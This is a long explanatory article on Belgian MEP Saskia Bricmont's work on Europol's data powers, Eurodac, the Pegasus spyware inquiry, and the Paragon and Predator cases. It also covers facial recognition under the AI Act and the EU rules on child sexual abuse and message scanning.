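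Bricmont returned to the subject in December 2023, when LIBE was preparing an opinion on Europol's budget. In Parltrack's *4 Amendments of Saskia BRICMONT related to 2023/2169(DEC)* (2023), she proposed deleting a paragraph that described the court's decision and welcomed Europol's efforts to follow the EDPS's recommendations. Removing the praise made sense from her point of view, but the deletion would also have removed an accurate account of a case her side had lost.

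Another of Bricmont's amendments cited a December 2022 audit by the European Data Protection Supervisor. The audit found that Europol had kept data on children under 15 who were not directly involved in serious offences, without clearly showing that this was necessary or proportionate. Bricmont called on Europol to carry out all ten of the audit's recommendations. She also raised reports that former Europol employees had lobbied the agency on subjects they had worked on there.

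### Migrant smuggling and Eurodac

In November 2023 the Commission proposed to expand Europol's role again, this time against migrant smuggling (2023/0438). It presented no impact assessment with the proposal, as had been the case with the forced labour ban. Bricmont was again shadow rapporteur. Parliament and the Council agreed on the law in 2025. It strengthens Europol's centre against migrant smuggling and requires governments to share more information with it.

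The dispute over Europol's data powers also arises in smuggling cases. A smuggler's phone contains names, numbers and photographs of the people who paid for the journey, many of them asylum seekers. Police may need this data to find the smuggler, but collecting it also puts the migrants into police files.

The EU has stored asylum seekers' fingerprints in its Eurodac database since 2003, originally to show which country should handle an asylum claim. If someone applies in Belgium and Eurodac shows that Italy took their fingerprints first, Belgium can ask Italy to take responsibility for the claim.

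Bricmont was shadow rapporteur on the reform of Eurodac and signed 79 amendments. Parliament adopted the reform in April 2024 as part of the EU's pact on migration and asylum, and the new rules have applied since June 2026. Eurodac now also stores facial images, names and copies of identity documents. Authorities take fingerprints and photographs from the age of six, down from fourteen.

Supporters of the lower age limit say that it helps authorities identify children who go missing or travel without their parents. This is a real benefit, but registration also carries a risk, because police and Europol can search Eurodac when they investigate serious crimes, even years after a child has applied for asylum. Most Europeans of the same age are not in any comparable database.

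### The new reform of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed a third expansion of Europol's powers. This time it wants to replace the 2016 regulation entirely, according to the European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation*. The proposal would double Europol's staff and widen its access to data, as Stanciuc reported in *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force* (2026). The Commission wants Europol to become a "global information hub" and plans for the new mandate to start on 1 January 2028.

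Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes major overhaul of Europol* puts the cost at an extra €1 billion for 2028 to 2034. Protect Not Surveil, a coalition of campaigners, puts it at €3 billion in EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026). The higher figure is probably Europol's whole budget for the period, not just the increase.

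The groups that supported the 2022 law had been calling for a stronger Europol. In April 2026, Renew published a plan to increase Europol's operational capacity, presented by Sophie Wilmès, a former Belgian prime minister, and another MEP. The EPP also wants to strengthen the agency.

Critics are most worried about data and AI. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) warns that Europol would gain unprecedented access to personal data from current and potential cross-border investigations. Under the 2022 law, Europol's power to process data on people outside the listed groups depends on a specific investigation. That limit would be much weaker if Europol could obtain such data when an investigation was only potential.

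Bricmont had already set out her position earlier in the year, when the home affairs commissioner, Magnus Brunner, presented his plans to LIBE. She said that police could share databases across borders only "without undermining data protection safeguards", according to Agence Europe's *Magnus Brunner unveils four strategic priorities for Europol’s next mandate*. At the same meeting Fabrice Leggeri, a French far-right MEP who used to run the EU's border agency, Frontex, wanted to free Europol from excessive regulation and worried that the EDPS might block its cooperation with other bodies.

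It is unclear whether Bricmont will negotiate on this reform herself. The European Parliament's list of her meetings includes one her staff held on the reform, but gives her role there as member, not shadow rapporteur. As LIBE coordinator, she will still have a say in how Greens/EFA handles the file.

She has continued to work on Europol's agreements with other countries, and in February 2026 she was the Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur on one that lets the agency cooperate with Ecuador against serious crime and terrorism. A formal agreement like this is closer to what she asked for in 2021 than a transfer of personal data based on Europol's own assessment.

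In 2021 she also proposed requiring a thorough evaluation of Europol's work before any further revision of its rules. The same question will come up in the negotiations on the new regulation, which Europol will follow under a new executive director. Jürgen Ebner, now the acting director, starts a four-year term on 16 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol appoints new director as leadership shifts during critical crime challenges* (2026).

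## Spyware, facial recognition and child abuse online

Spyware collects new data from a phone that its owner is still using, whereas the fight over Europol was about data that police had already collected. The best-known spyware is Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments.

Whoever controls Pegasus can use an infected phone's microphone and camera and read its files, passwords, emails and message history, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Zero-click spyware*. Encrypted apps such as Signal don't prevent this, because messages have to be readable on the phone itself. Some infections work without anyone clicking a link or opening an attachment, so even careful owners are at risk.

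In July 2021 a group of journalists and researchers reported on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers that may have been Pegasus targets, according to the European Parliament's *Investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration in the application of Union law* (2023). In March 2022 Parliament set up a committee of inquiry, PEGA, which lasted until July 2023.

### The Pegasus inquiry

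Bricmont was the Greens/EFA coordinator on the committee, worked on the hearings and visits, and argued the case in public. She did not negotiate the committee's recommendations. Parltrack's *Recommendation to the Council and the Commission* lists Hannah Neumann, a German Green, as the group's shadow rapporteur.

Governments gave the committee little help. In *Listening in on the lives of others*, an article for the online magazine Social Europe, Bricmont wrote that the Polish authorities had refused to meet the visiting MEPs and that hardly any country had filled in a questionnaire about its use of spyware. The committee did confirm that 14 member states had bought from NSO. In the article, Bricmont mainly criticised governments for citing "national security" to avoid answering questions. She accepted that security was a legitimate goal, but not that invoking it should end all scrutiny.

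She wanted the Commission to investigate such cases "hand in hand with Europol", because she did not trust governments to investigate themselves. She had just opposed Europol's new powers, but that objection concerned data on people under no suspicion, whereas an inquiry into illegal hacking has a defined subject.

The committee was divided over Spain, where spyware had targeted more than sixty people close to the Catalan independence movement. The Spanish government said it had court permission to spy on 18 of them, while another 47 did not know who had spied on them or why. In late 2022, Bricmont told the Catalan news site ElNacional.cat that the larger political groups, influenced by their Spanish members, had allowed only one victim to speak at the hearing on Spain. The Greens and the Left then held their own session with more victims.

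But by her own account, she had also helped get a critic of the research on the Catalan cases dropped from the panel to make room for that one victim. This weakens her complaint, because the committee relied on outside researchers and so had good reason to hear from their critics. Her group also had a direct interest in the case, since two of its Catalan MEPs, Diana Riba i Giner and Jordi Solé, were among the targets. Riba i Giner was vice-chair of the inquiry.

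The committee adopted its findings in May 2023 by 30 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions. They differed a lot from country to country, according to the European Parliament's *Spyware*:

| Country | What the committee found |
|---|---|
| Hungary | Spyware was part of a government campaign to destroy media freedom |
| Poland | Pegasus was part of a system for watching the opposition and keeping the government in power |
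| Greece | Spyware served political and financial gain case by case, without an overall authoritarian plan |
| Cyprus | The country was a major export hub for spyware |
| Spain | The courts were independent and safeguards sufficient, but questions remained, above all about the 47 unexplained cases |

The verdict on Spain was milder than Bricmont's. She had told ElNacional.cat that Spain did not respect democratic principles or judicial independence when dealing with Catalans. She had also suspected Spain of stalling until it was too late for the committee to visit, but the visit went ahead.

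### A ban or strict conditions

Parliament adopted the recommendations on 15 June 2023 by 411 votes to 97, with 37 abstentions. They would allow a country to use spyware only if it had investigated past abuse, brought its law into line with European court rulings, involved Europol in investigations and repealed unlawful export licences. The Commission was to check by the end of the year whether countries met these conditions.

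Under the European Parliament's *Recommendation to the Council and the Commission*, companies could sell spyware only to public authorities on a closed list, and an independent body could audit what a country buys. Targets and other people whose data was captured would learn about the surveillance afterwards. A new EU Tech Lab would check the phones of people who suspect an infection.

Bricmont had wanted to go further, and in 2022 favoured a moratorium on spyware followed by a ban because she thought such an intrusive tool could never be proportionate. After the plenary vote, the European Parliament reported that Jeroen Lenaers, the Dutch conservative who chaired the committee, had argued against a ban. He considered spyware useful against serious crime as long as a court authorised it and an independent body supervised it.

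There may be cases in which a judge could reasonably allow police into a terrorist's phone, but Lenaers's conditions depend on courts and watchdogs that some of the governments under investigation had weakened. Bricmont seems to have seen the recommendations as a way around the disagreement. In Social Europe's *After the Pegasus inquiry*, she wrote that the conditions should lead to a moratorium in practice, and that another demand, for legal limits to be built into spyware's design, would make Pegasus effectively unusable. This was optimistic, since the recommendations were not binding.

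### The Commission's answer

The Commission's first reply ran to 15 pages and offered non-legislative measures. Bricmont told the news site Euractiv that this was "obviously not enough" and blamed "a lack of political will", according to The European Conservative's *EU Parliament Wants Further Spyware Investigation*. In November 2023 Parliament voted 425 to 108 to complain formally in its *Resolution on the lack of legislative follow-up by the Commission* (2023). By then Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, had turned out to be a target of Predator, a rival to Pegasus.

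In its formal reply, *Suite donnée à la résolution non législative du Parlement européen sur l’absence* (2024), the European Commission condemned illegal hacking but said that it had no power to investigate and no access to the files, so it could not judge whether national security was at stake in a particular case. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so Bricmont's idea of a Commission-led investigation would have needed powers that governments were unlikely to grant.

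Her position on legislation was stronger. According to the same reply, hacking a journalist's or lawyer's phone can restrict their freedom to provide services in other EU countries, which EU law protects. If the Commission accepts this argument, it has at least some basis for proposing rules.

It pointed instead to laws already under way, above all the European Media Freedom Act. The act bans the use of spyware against journalists, except as a last resort in investigations of serious crime. Bricmont had called the proposal "a very important step forward" in a December 2022 interview, *In the name of national security* (Bricmont, Rothe and McCutcheon, 2022). But she doubted that it would overcome the national security problem, and she wanted sanctions for governments that broke it. She also asked for immediate help for journalists, including phone checks that would not expose their sources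 to the authorities. The spyware rules have applied since August 2025, but they do not protect opposition politicians or activists.

### Paragon in Italy

In early 2025 WhatsApp told about 90 people that they had been targeted with Graphite, spyware from Paragon Solutions, a company founded in Israel. The targets in Italy included Francesco Cancellato, editor-in-chief of the news site Fanpage, and two founders of Mediterranea Saving Humans, which rescues migrants at sea, according to the Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware*. Naughtie (2025) reports in *Italian government denies illegal spying on journalists and activists using military-grade software* that a minister confirmed Italy had a contract with Paragon but denied any illegal use.

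Bricmont complained in Greens/EFA's *Paragon* (2025) that the Commission "has not taken a single step" on the inquiry's recommendations. This was a little harsh given the media law, though the Commission had proposed it before the inquiry ended.

On 30 May 2025 she joined a visit to Rome organised by MEPs from the Socialist group. It was not an official mission of Parliament. The programme in the S&D Group's *Media Advisory* included victims, Italian MPs and Vittorio Rizzi, who headed the department that coordinates the intelligence services. Bricmont's published meetings for that day are with Amnesty International and three journalists' organisations.

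The Italian government had reportedly approved the surveillance of activists, with judicial authorisation, but it denied hacking Cancellato. In March 2026 prosecutors confirmed that someone had hacked him and two activists at the same time in late 2024. They suspected a single "infection campaign", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy prosecutors confirm activists and journalist targeted with Paragon Solutions spyware* (2026). This does not prove who hacked Cancellato, but it makes a link between his case and the others more likely.

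### Public money and exports

European public money had also reached the spyware industry. In autumn 2025 Bricmont was the second signatory of a letter asking the Commission to exclude spyware vendors from all future EU funding (Riba i Giner, Bricmont and colleagues, 2025). Parliament also held a hearing on the European Investment Fund's indirect financing of an Israeli company. The fund said it had invested through another fund when the company was developing interception tools only for democratic governments, and that it no longer invests through such structures. Bricmont was not satisfied and called the problem "eminently political", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and European Investment Fund at European Parliament hearing*.

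Bricmont's work on trade overlaps with her work on surveillance when it comes to spyware exports. Under a 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, a company needs a licence to sell surveillance technology outside the EU. National authorities issue the licences, so a government that wants to help a local company also decides whether that company's customers are acceptable. The inquiry found that spyware had gone from Greece to countries with poor human rights records. More recently, leaked documents showed that Bulgaria had licensed sales to governments accused of repression, according to TNW's *Pegasus hack of the EU’s own spyware investigator*. Bricmont discussed spyware and dual-use goods with Human Rights Watch in March 2026.

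### Predator in Greece

The Greek scandal began in March 2022, when the journalist Thanasis Koukakis discovered Predator on his phone. Four months later Nikos Androulakis, an opposition leader who was then also an MEP, learned that he had been a target too, according to Amnesty International's *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026). The national intelligence service had separately wiretapped Koukakis.

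In her 2022 interview, Bricmont criticised the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, for saying that Brussels should wait for the Greek courts. She thought waiting would be right for countries that respected the rule of law, but that Greece was not one of them.

The courts have since proved her partly wrong. On 26 February 2026 an Athens court sentenced four people, two Greeks and two Israelis, to 126 years and 8 months in prison each. They remain free while they appeal. But in July 2024 the Supreme Court had cleared the intelligence services and political officials of wrongdoing. A prosecutor has now ordered an espionage investigation, according to the European Parliament's *Rule of law in Greece* (2026), which reopens the question of who else was involved. Bricmont spoke in Parliament's debate on the convictions on 11 March 2026, which ended without a resolution.

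The inquiry itself had been a target of spyware. In July 2026 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that the phone of Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek substitute member of PEGA, had been infected in October 2022 and March 2023. Citizen Lab's *Espionage Against the European Parliament* (2026) does not identify the government responsible. There is no sign that it was Greece, and a Pegasus customer that had hacked Russian and Belarusian exiles may have carried out at least one of the infections, according to EDRi's *Joint Statement* (2026). Whoever infected the phone may have seen the committee's confidential papers.

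### Facial recognition and the AI Act

Spyware targets chosen people, while live facial recognition in a station checks everyone who walks past the camera. The software turns each face into measurements and compares them with a list of wanted or missing people.

Bricmont's documented role in the debate over facial recognition is small. Parltrack's *Oral questions of Saskia BRICMONT* includes one on facial recognition and identification in publicly accessible spaces. An MEP needs the backing of a committee, a political group or a twentieth of all MEPs to table this kind of question, which is meant to be answered in the chamber.

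Bricmont was neither rapporteur nor shadow rapporteur on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, was one of the group's negotiators on it. Bricmont's closest legislative work on AI was therefore on its use by Europol. In September 2025 she met Freedom Not Fear, a network of campaigners, about mass surveillance.

The Commission's 2021 proposal banned live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. Parliament removed the exceptions in June 2023, after the EPP tried and failed to keep some of them. The governments insisted on the exceptions, and the final law of 2024 is much closer to the original proposal.

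| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live recognition in public places | Banned for police, with exceptions | Banned for everyone | Banned for police, with exceptions |
| Searching recorded footage | Allowed as a high-risk use | Only with a court's permission, for serious crimes | Allowed for police, with authorisation and a link to a crime |

The governments argued that police should not have to give up a tool that could find an abducted child, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or locate a suspect in a serious crime. The final law makes exceptions for these three purposes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, but in an emergency police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions.

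These rules do limit when police can switch the system on, but looking for one person still means scanning everyone. If 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and the software wrongly matches one in a thousand, police will get about a hundred false alarms, even if the suspect never comes. More accurate software would reduce that number, but it would still check all 100,000 faces. Supporters of a full ban also feared that once cities had installed the cameras, governments would add to the list of permitted uses.

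The act does not cover AI that governments use solely for national security, so intelligence services are largely outside the EU's rules on facial recognition, as they are on spyware.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which amends the act. Its main purpose was to give companies up to 16 more months to comply with rules on high-risk AI that were due to apply in August 2026. The negotiations also produced a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people. Greens/EFA claimed credit for the ban in June 2026 and called the original plan a "deregulation attempt".

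Bricmont does not seem to have taken a public position on the AI Omnibus, and it is not among the files she shadowed. (Her published meeting about "Omnibus 1" concerned a different law, on companies' sustainability reporting and due diligence.)

### The directive on child sexual abuse

Bricmont has a much larger role in the revision of the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. She became a shadow rapporteur for it on 26 September 2024, according to MP of the Week. Ten of the 16 meetings she has published as a shadow rapporteur this term are about the revision. The groups she met include child protection organisations such as Eurochild and Belgium's Child Focus, but also Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email.

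The directive specifies which acts governments must treat as crimes, what penalties they must set and how long victims have to come forward. The Commission proposed the new version in February 2024, partly because of AI. The 2011 law already covers realistic images of children who do not exist. But it lets countries exempt people who make such images only for themselves, if they use no pictures of real children and there is no risk that the images will spread.

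That exemption is hard to apply to AI, because a user may not know which photographs a model was trained on. The Commission's proposal makes explicit that the law covers AI-generated images. Parliament also wants to make it a crime to create or distribute AI systems designed to produce them. This would let police act against the maker of such a tool before anyone has used it.

Parliament debated the directive on 17 June 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes of the Sitting of 17 June 2025* (2026), and adopted its position by 599 votes to 2, with 62 abstentions. Parliament wants to abolish time limits for prosecution because many victims speak about the abuse only decades later. Bricmont's staff were still holding meetings about this in January 2026. It is unclear whether the negotiators have since agreed on a final text.

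### Scanning private messages

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate regulation, which critics call "chat control". Unlike the directive, it would have allowed authorities to order a service to search messages for child abuse material, even in encrypted chats. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the service would have to check it on the user's phone before encrypting it. Parliament's 2023 position on the regulation excluded encrypted messages.

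While that proposal is under negotiation, a temporary law has let companies scan messages voluntarily. It expired in April 2026 and returned in July. Platforms can again look for known abuse images and analyse text for signs that someone plans to abuse a child, according to *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* (Dreyer, 2026). End-to-end encrypted chats and audio are exempt.

The law returned even though most of the MEPs who voted opposed it, according to Greens/EFA's *ChatControl return*. To reject a text at second reading, Parliament needs an absolute majority, which was 361 votes at the time, and opponents did not reach it. Greens/EFA called this an "undemocratic manoeuvre". The majority rule is a normal part of EU lawmaking, but the group had reason to be annoyed because Parliament had already rejected an extension twice. A Greens/EFA amendment did secure protection for encrypted messages.

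The group's lead MEP on this was Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate. Bricmont met the Internet Society about encryption in October 2024, and she supported the Pegasus recommendations, one of which is not to weaken end-to-end encryption. She therefore probably opposes scanning encrypted chats, but her view on scanning other messages is unclear. She also spoke in a debate on child sexual abuse online on 11 March 2026, the same day as the debate on Predator.

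Child protection groups that support scanning, such as ECPAT, reply that privacy also matters to the children shown, who suffer again each time someone shares the pictures. They point out that software can recognise a known image by its digital fingerprint without anyone reading the conversation. As evidence that scanning matters, they note that Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU in December 2020 because of a change in the law, and reports from the EU to the main American clearing house fell by more than half within months.

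This is a good argument for searching for known images, where mistakes are rare. It is weaker for analysing text, because software can easily misread a joke or a conversation between teenagers. The exemption for encrypted chats covers WhatsApp and most private conversations on Messenger. Police can still investigate abusers there through victims' reports, undercover work and seized phones, but they will miss some cases that scanning would have found.
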